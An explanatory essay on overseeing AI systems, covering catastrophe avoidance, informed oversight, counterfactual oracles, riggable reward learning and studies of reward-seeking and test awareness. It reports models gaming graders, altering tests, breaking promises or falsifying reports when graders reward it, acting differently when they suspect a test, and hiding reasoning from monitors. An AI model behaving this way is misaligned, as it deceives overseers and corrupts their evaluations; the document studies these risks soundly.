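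If each fault is a mistaken $50 refund, 100 faults cost $5,000, which the shop can probably afford. But the shop may not survive 100 faults that each permanently delete a customer's records. Labelling every decision wouldn't prevent even the first deletion, because the label comes after the decision. To prevent irreversible harm, somebody has to stop the system before it acts.

Christiano's 2016 post *learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as something so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. Ordinary machine learning can't reliably avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. Christiano's alternative assumes a judge who can also recognise catastrophes in invented transcripts, so training can look for them before the system does anything real. A second program acts as the environment and tries to lead the system into a catastrophe. Whenever it succeeds,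 the transcript goes into the training data with a reward of −1. The system starts its real work only after the second program has failed many times in a row.

Christiano says this has serious problems and probably can't work alone. Failing to find a catastrophe is reassuring only if the second program is good at looking, and checking every possible environment would take far too long. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same concern about current methods, which search for inputs that make a system behave catastrophically, because there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. *Online Learning 2* gives conditions under which a system can learn to avoid catastrophes, including a training phase in which failures do no harm and a partly correct idea of where catastrophes occur. It describes both as hard to arrange.

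Larger penalties can make up for rare checks if the system can calculate the expected penalty. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If a forbidden action gains 1 and the overseer catches it 1% of the time, any penalty above 100 makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. But a system that learns only from penalties it has received will commit about 100 faults for each penalty.

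Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a larger penalty may make no difference. If three of four attempts score 1, the fourth gets the same advantage whether it scores 0 or −100.

### Judging a single decision

Each label takes more work as the system grows, although the number of labels needed may stay the same. A mailbox owner who takes three seconds to judge an email can label 1,000 of them in 50 minutes. A programmer who takes three hours to check a sample of a coding agent's work would need 3,000 hours to label 1,000 samples, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

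Extra time doesn't always help. If no reviewer ever notices a certain kind of bad refund, labelling every decision would still show none.

Christiano calls one version of this difficulty the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from a more intelligent agent B. B wants A to maximise U(y), the output's actual quality. This works if B(y) is the best estimate of U(y) that anyone could make with A's knowledge. But A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had, so B may not know what A knows about the output, despite being more intelligent.

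For example, A might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions but hand over only part of the grid. B can find solutions too, but most won't match that part, so B may be unable to tell whether the partial grid can be completed. In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score, so A has no reason to leave messages out.

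In the Sudoku case, A can prove its answer is good by showing the full grid, and B can reward it for doing so. A can't prove in this way that a picture contains no hidden message. A comment on the Arbital page adds that real decisions usually have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get A to reveal the arguments against its own output.

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see how A produced its output. This works only if the overseer can understand A's internal workings. It also conflicts with Anthropic's policy, described earlier, of keeping a model's written reasoning away from its graders.

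The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a possible tool that would use what happens inside a model to tell whether an output looks good "for the right reasons". The tool is an optional part of a larger programme whose main ingredients don't yet exist.

Christiano's other suggestion is to give the overseer AI assistants. As Kumar describes it, people would use each system to help them evaluate the next, more capable one. A less capable system may still check a lot of material quickly. But Christiano worries that the result could resemble a large organisation whose work is too complex for any one member to understand, and which ends up pursuing goals that people wouldn't like.

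### Answers that nobody reads

So far, the overseer's judgement has not depended on what the system predicted. But people who act on a prediction can change the result, which is a problem for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions.

Suppose a bank asks an oracle how many customers will withdraw their savings tomorrow, and publishes the answer. If the forecast is below 500, customers stay calm and 100 of them withdraw. If it is 500 or more, they panic and 5,000 withdraw. Forecasts of 100 and 5,000 would both be correct, so rewarding the oracle for accuracy does not favor the harmless one. The oracle's advice can therefore change the outcome it predicts, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists as a fundamental issue for oracles.

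*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. A random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle receives a score only when this happens. When nobody reads the bank's forecast, 100 customers withdraw, so 100 is the only answer that scores well.

The design also makes warnings possible. If people read a flood forecast and repair the dam, the flood never happens, and an ordinary score would penalize the oracle for a useful warning. When the answer is hidden, the forecast can come true, but nobody can use the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses to choose them. This variant doesn't withhold real warnings, but its answers are only as good as the oracle's model of that world.

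Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that this is the same idea as Christiano's. Hiding the answer means that the random draw has selected the episode for training. The system keeps learning while in use, from labels supplied by people or events that the answer couldn't have influenced. People may see the question, but the answer must stay hidden until the label exists. In counterfactual oversight, the hidden answer is the system's prediction of what the overseer will say.

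Dai originally thought that this arrangement ruled out tampering with the score, since a simple program would compare the stored answer with the label. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might manipulate. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't push the system towards doing so.

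Dai then noticed that training could still produce either a system that tries to match the label or one that tries to make the machine report a match. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so we can't tell from the labels which one training has produced. Even a system that does try to match the label might do so by changing the label. We want a system that ignores any influence it has over the label, which Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

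Another commenter, Ofer, described a training method that would favour tampering with later episodes. It keeps a model's parameters when the model succeeds and replaces them at random when it fails, so the models that last are those that make themselves succeed at future tasks. Ofer later agreed that this doesn't apply to gradient descent, though it might apply to evolutionary methods. Evan Hubinger thought that a system could still come to care about later episodes, because such systems might be easier to find in training.

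Dai lists other problems, such as a system that performs badly while it adjusts to new conditions, or one that makes small errors in imitating a human overseer and ends up with values no human has. Dai therefore thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the counterfactual oracle safe.

### When a system can influence what it learns to value

Random selection can't protect against a system that changes its overseers' standards. If a chatbot flatters people until they expect flattery, a random sample of their labels will accurately reflect the standards the chatbot has created.

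*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says, and rewards come more easily to bankers. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

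A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. A process can be neither. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is still 50%, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

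Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent that pursues whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write that reward itself. Doing so gains it nothing if its goal is instead the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

The test used a small grid where the money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The fixed policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. An agent that asks nobody treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

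| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

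In the first two cases, the agents had already learned what the parents would say. The ordinary agent walked to the mother for an answer it could predict, or avoided both parents because the answer would have lowered its reward. The counterfactual agent went straight to the right square.

Armstrong and colleagues told the counterfactual agent which policy to imagine, and the grid was simple enough for it to learn the mother's answer. Outside a grid, someone has to estimate what people would have said without the system. Switching the system off on randomly chosen days would give some evidence, as long as its influence from other days didn't carry over.

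The remedy also requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent, because a learning process that people can change while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### When some rewards are never visible

Labelling a random share of decisions requires that someone can judge any decision that might be drawn, and often some of them can't be judged. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) gives the example of a robot that waters houseplants and gets feedback only when its owner is at home or where the owner has installed a sensor.

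The way a program records a missing reward can create an incentive. In one simulation, a robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When the program recorded unseen rewards as zero, the robot learned to ask all the time, because watering a plant without monitoring seemed to earn nothing. When a reward model filled in the missing values, the robot soon stopped asking and did almost as well as possible.

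In another simulation, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. Its experience was equally consistent with plants on the right needing water and not needing it, so no amount of experience could prove which policy was best. The reward model nevertheless generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right, and the robot watered both sides properly. The model's average squared error on the right was 1.004 times its error on the left.

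Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right side only, with a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different to it. The error on the right was now more than two billion times the error on the left. The ratio is that large mostly because the fit on the left was almost perfect, so an overseer who checked only that side would have seen nearly flawless predictions and no sign of the error on the right.

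Whether the robot generalised correctly therefore depended on a fact about the right side that it could not learn. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes looking for a policy that does best in the worst case when some rewards can never be observed. This approach would protect the cacti, but a robot that applied it separately to each side of the room would also leave the ordinary plants on the right dry.

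As a compromise, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, repeatedly drew ten, and improved the policy for the one or the five under which it did worst. The models' predictions were similar for familiar plants but varied for unfamiliar ones. The original robot watered one unfamiliar plant, whose code was the exact opposite of a cactus's, about four times per episode, more often than any group of ordinary plants on the left. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more than the original robot did.

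This caution works only where the models disagree. If all 500 had made the same mistake about cacti, the robot would have kept watering them. Labelling a random 1% of its actions on the right would have revealed the penalty after an average of about 100 cactus waterings, but only if someone could go there and look.

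## Whether trained systems pursue reward, and what that does to tests

When an overseer picks decisions to check at random after the system has made them, the system can't know which ones to be careful about. Ordinary tests lack this protection, because a system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Whether it would do so depends on what it learned from its rewards.

Suppose training rewards a coding model whenever its program passes the tests. The model might learn to write working programs, or it might learn to write whatever it predicts will pass. If the tests are good, both policies produce the same programs and earn the same rewards, so even someone with a perfect reward log couldn't tell which one the model had learned. The policies may produce different programs only when the model isn't being scored, or when it predicts that it won't be.

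A model that writes whatever it expects will pass the tests is reward-seeking, because its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. It might treat a high score as an end in itself, which researchers call *terminal* reward-seeking. It might instead pursue the score to get something else, such as keeping its current goals through further training, which is called *instrumental* reward-seeking.

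### Whether reward is a likely goal

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued in online debates that reward is a hard goal for a system to learn. During an episode, a model reads text or watches video, but it doesn't see its reward, which training applies afterwards. Ngo compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring about their children, whom they can see. Reward is also abstract, and its meaning depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, for example, "reward" could mean the score or the advantage.

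Ngo adds that a system that wanted reward for its own sake would also act strangely in ordinary use. If nobody planned to train on its work, its priority would be to persuade someone to put that work into the training data, and people would notice. Ngo does find it plausible that a system would aim for reward within the current episode, or pursue it as a means to some other long-term goal, but not that reward itself would become the long-term goal.

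Alex Turner argues more generally that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and need not become the system's aim. Suppose a robot earns rewards for picking up rubbish and later discovers a button that delivers reward directly. If training has made it care about picking up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Some researchers replied that the field already understood this, and one preferred the weaker claim that a system won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

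Paul Christiano expects training to favour models that aim for reward, because graders make mistakes. Suppose honest programs pass the tests in 95 of 100 tasks, but the tests for the other five contain errors, so only programs written to fit those errors pass. A model that simply does the tasks scores 95, while one that works out what will pass the tests scores 100. Christiano also thinks the comparison with genes is poor, since people didn't know about genes while they were evolving, whereas a language model will understand the idea of reward during its training.

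Training finds the better-scoring policy sooner if the model tries it more often. If the model writes to fit the error in 1% of its attempts at those five tasks, about 3.9% of their groups of four contain such an attempt, or about one group in 500 across all the tasks. In nearly all of those groups it is the only attempt that passes, so it gets an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more common. If the model never tries it, training can't reinforce it. This fits both Turner's account of what reward does and Christiano's prediction. The arithmetic is the same whether the model is learning to predict its graders in general or learning one fixed trick for one kind of faulty test.

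Christiano thinks there is a roughly even chance that systems will come to aim for reward before they are capable enough to take over AI safety research. He admits that systems with various mixtures of simpler habits might score nearly as well as systems that aim for reward.

More complicated training seems to make a goal such as "a high number on this computer" less likely, and a general habit of modelling graders more likely. With dozens of graders, no single thing in the world corresponds to "the reward", so a model is less likely to pursue it. But the model would also need a longer list of separate tricks, whereas a single policy of working out what the current grader scores highly can be used in every environment. The Claude model with a hidden objective, described earlier, exploited errors that its rewards had never covered, although its developers had first taught it about those errors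 in documents.

### What reward means after training

Ngo also objects that reward has no meaning outside training. Christiano replies that developers already train on random samples of ordinary use, so the reward for an episode of ordinary use is the score it would have received if the developer had drawn it for training. This counterfactual is well defined because only the draw has to change. A system might understand "reward" in other ways, such as whatever the physical equipment records, but Christiano thinks nearly all of them lead to much the same behavior. If one led to behavior people disliked, they would probably train on those episodes and correct it.

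Ngo offers a case where this reading seems to predict absurd behaviour. Suppose a company credibly tells a system that an episode will be used for training only if the system misbehaves badly in it. A system that maximises its reward in the episodes used for training would then misbehave just enough to get its episode included. Christiano answers that the misbehaviour would earn a low reward, so training would discourage it. The system would learn to ignore its influence over which episodes the company uses, and to act as if the company were going to use the current one.

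Christiano's answer depends on what training compares the score with. Suppose good behaviour would score 1, mild misbehaviour scores 0.2 and severe misbehaviour scores 0, and the company trains only on misbehaviour. If training compares every score with 1, both kinds of misbehaviour have a negative advantage and become rarer. GRPO instead compares scores within a group, which here would contain only misbehaviour. In a group that scores 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the two mild attempts have an advantage of +1, so training makes mild misbehaviour more common. This resembles what Ngo predicted, but it can happen even if the system doesn't care about reward. Including ordinary episodes in each group would fix this.

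In a harder case from the same discussion, a copy of the system is running on a distant server after an explosion has destroyed the laboratory, including the equipment that recorded its rewards. No training is under way. To ask what score the episode would have received, we have to imagine more than a different draw. We also have to suppose that the laboratory still exists and that the grader has a standard for situations it never scored, and different suppositions give different rewards.

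Christiano accepts that reward is ambiguous here but denies that the ambiguity matters in typical use, where the meaning is clear. Ngo lists several goals that would match reward throughout training and diverge from it only afterwards, such as impressing the network that predicts the score or keeping low scores off the specific computers used in training. Christiano thinks a system with any of these goals would still do something harmful once in use. Ngo thinks interfering with the training equipment is quite different from doing well at tasks, and that the step from doing well to interfering is unproven.

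At least in typical use, experiments can test whether a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change, despite the dispute.

### Two copies taught opposite facts

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers Python lists built with a "comprehension" and users prefer lists built with a loop. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. About 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, described each party's preference. None showed a model acting on a preference, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

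If the researchers had instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might not have believed it, or might have taken it for a test and done whatever it thought the testers wanted.

Setting the grader's preferences against another party's addresses a different problem. If a model learns only that graders like comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and wrote comprehensions.

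A shorter account of the experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the other party. The first rate is how often f appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't. The second is how often f appears when those beliefs are reversed. If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model always follows its own preference, both copies might use them 90% of the time, and the gap would be zero. If the model sides with the other party, the gap is negative.

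The researchers used the change in log odds when averaging over many tests, because a rate that starts near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

### Checking the measure on known models

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned that way, but an investigator testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to allow for that.

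Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models it had trained on coding tasks where they could earn rewards by altering the tests. After this training, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something broader than altering tests.

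### Promises and graders

The researchers then measured the grader gap at four points in a reward-training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap rose during the run. When they set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences it had read about. The grader gap clearly rose on short Python tasks and on a test that involved a promise, but the results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

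In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
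|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model mostly did what the grader favored in both conditions. In one of them, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so someone who saw only that result would have called the model honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

In the early model, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The 87% is close to the late model's original rate. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, which may have made the lesson easier to apply there than in unfamiliar work.

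### What the gap leaves open

A positive gap doesn't show how often a model seeks reward in ordinary use. The researchers gave the model a vivid belief about the grader that conflicted with what someone else wanted, whereas in most work the two agree. Their tasks were mostly short programming exercises. They also compared the grader with only a few other parties, and something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might have influenced the model more.

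A gap near zero is also hard to interpret. With a new model, it might mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or that it didn't learn the invented facts from the documents well enough to use them. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Models could often recall the invented facts when asked directly but failed to use them in complicated tasks.

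The method also draws its conclusion about the original from measurements of altered copies. Part of the gap could have arisen because the extra training changed something besides the intended beliefs. Differences in how convincing the documents were might favour one party, but they wouldn't easily explain a rise during training, because every stage received the same documents.

The experiment also doesn't identify which rewards made the late model more sensitive to the grader, because it shows the rise in a single training run, with no second run under different graders for comparison. It can't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking either, since both make the model's behavior depend on what the grader rewards.

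### Models that reason about their graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on what models write about grading and oversight in their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this reasoning *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game. It covers thoughts about hidden tests, reward or monitoring that the task doesn't mention, whether or not the model is right about them.

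Near the start of the same o3 run, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 2% of samples from such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%. This part of training contained no alignment environments. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero, although more general reasoning about graders increased there too.

The increase also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. When asked directly to tell tests from real use, the model was not significantly better at the end of the run than at the beginning. It seems only to have become more likely to bring up the subject.

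The consequences of a test score also mattered. Reasoning about being tested increased over training when the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would prevent its release, but not when they said that scoring *below* the threshold would prevent it.

After this run, OpenAI gave o3 its safety training and released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the model at the end of the run with the released version.

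| Test | Samples with reasoning about graders or oversight | Samples with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| High scores prevent release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log test may have succeeded, but the same figures would appear if the model had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders while still acting on them. The researchers say they can't yet tell which happened.

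Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a ChatGPT sample. The model did not show awareness of where it was actually running in any of those samples.

### When a system treats tests differently

A test shows how a system behaves in ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way when tested. Suppose an AI support agent breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary requests but in only 1% of requests it believes are tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, just over a quarter of the true rate. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

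This problem resembles the one with the earlier log of strong and weak models, which left out each task's difficulty. Here the missing variable is what the system believed about its situation. An investigator could discard every test in which the agent wrote that it was being tested, but tests it recognised without saying so would remain. The 20.6% figure for o3 has the same limitation, since it includes only cases where the model wrote this down.

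Recognizing a test does affect a model's behavior in at least some cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier work in which the released version of o3's remarks about alignment tests influenced how often it misbehaved. Removing the idea of a test may not fix this. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make a situation seem more like real use, misbehavior rose in some tests and fell in others. In some tests, it disappeared whether they made the situation seem more like real use or more like a test.

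Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Højmark and colleagues note that METR, which evaluates AI models, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. If a model exploits graders mainly in tasks that look graded, such a result overstates how much it would cheat in a conversation about software design.

Testers can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real conversations, but these contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that testers most need to know about. Labelling decisions at random, with the same chance for each, also helps because it gives a reward-seeking system reason to act as the overseer would like in every decision, though it also gives the system reason to exploit the overseer's mistakes throughout.

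### Disputes over what the evidence means

One critic of the March study argues that metagaming isn't a well-defined property of a model, because whether grading lies "outside" a task depends on what the task's author had in mind. Someone who writes a coding exercise may want the model to reason about how a grader will mark it, while someone else may send the same text and be alarmed by that reasoning. The model has only the text, so it can't infer what the author meant without reasoning about the author.

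The critic's main example is a question about whether a passage is part of a process by which developers oversee the model. The model tries to recall which dataset the question came from, which is a reasonable way to approach such an odd question and hardly a sign of misconduct. A co-author of the study replied that this case was included to show how tangled the reasoning can get, and that other cases are clearer, such as when a model's reasoning considers whether a monitor will catch it cheating although nobody has mentioned one. The study also says that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. The objection weakens any attempt to treat the rate of metagaming as a measure of bad intent, but it has less force against the contrastive-belief experiment, which measures what models do.

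The same critic accepts that experiment but doubts that it describes models in general. If models always tried to work out how they were being scored and maximise their score, the critic argues, they would be nearly useless for everyday work, and they aren't. The critic distinguishes fixed habits that rewards instilled, such as an irritating turn of phrase that a model keeps using after the user objects, from flexible pursuit of reward, which changes with the evidence about the grader. On this view, ordinary use mostly shows the habits, and flexible pursuit appears in tasks that look graded.

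Others report that models regularly cheat when they use them for coding. One commenter suggests that the difference depends on whether the model runs for a long time unsupervised or for a short time with a person checking repeatedly. Researchers could test either idea by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score, or with and without regular check-ins. The critic has informally tried the visible-score test and found that models fixate on the number, but this is only anecdotal evidence. The disagreement is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests, because Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation.

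*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up to the March study, tried to remove the question of whether a situation is real. The model receives a simple instruction about which kind of number to output and a hint that a grader rewards the other kind. Later versions from the o3 run followed the hint more often. They followed it when its label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so they weren't just copying any number they saw. Some still followed the hint after the researchers told them that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review their reasoning.

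Readers disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that a model with a secret long-term goal wouldn't reveal itself over something so trivial, so this one was probably just pursuing the reward. A defender of the study replied that developers don't usually retrain a model heavily over a small lapse, so a model with such a goal might see little risk in taking the reward. The written reasoning of the model in the study went back and forth so much that it could support either interpretation.

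### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable source. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The accidents described earlier, in which graders saw private reasoning, could make written reasoning even less reliable.

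The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. For example, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six.

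Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) say that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, while reward training and training on other models' outputs can increase control over what the reasoning contains. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.
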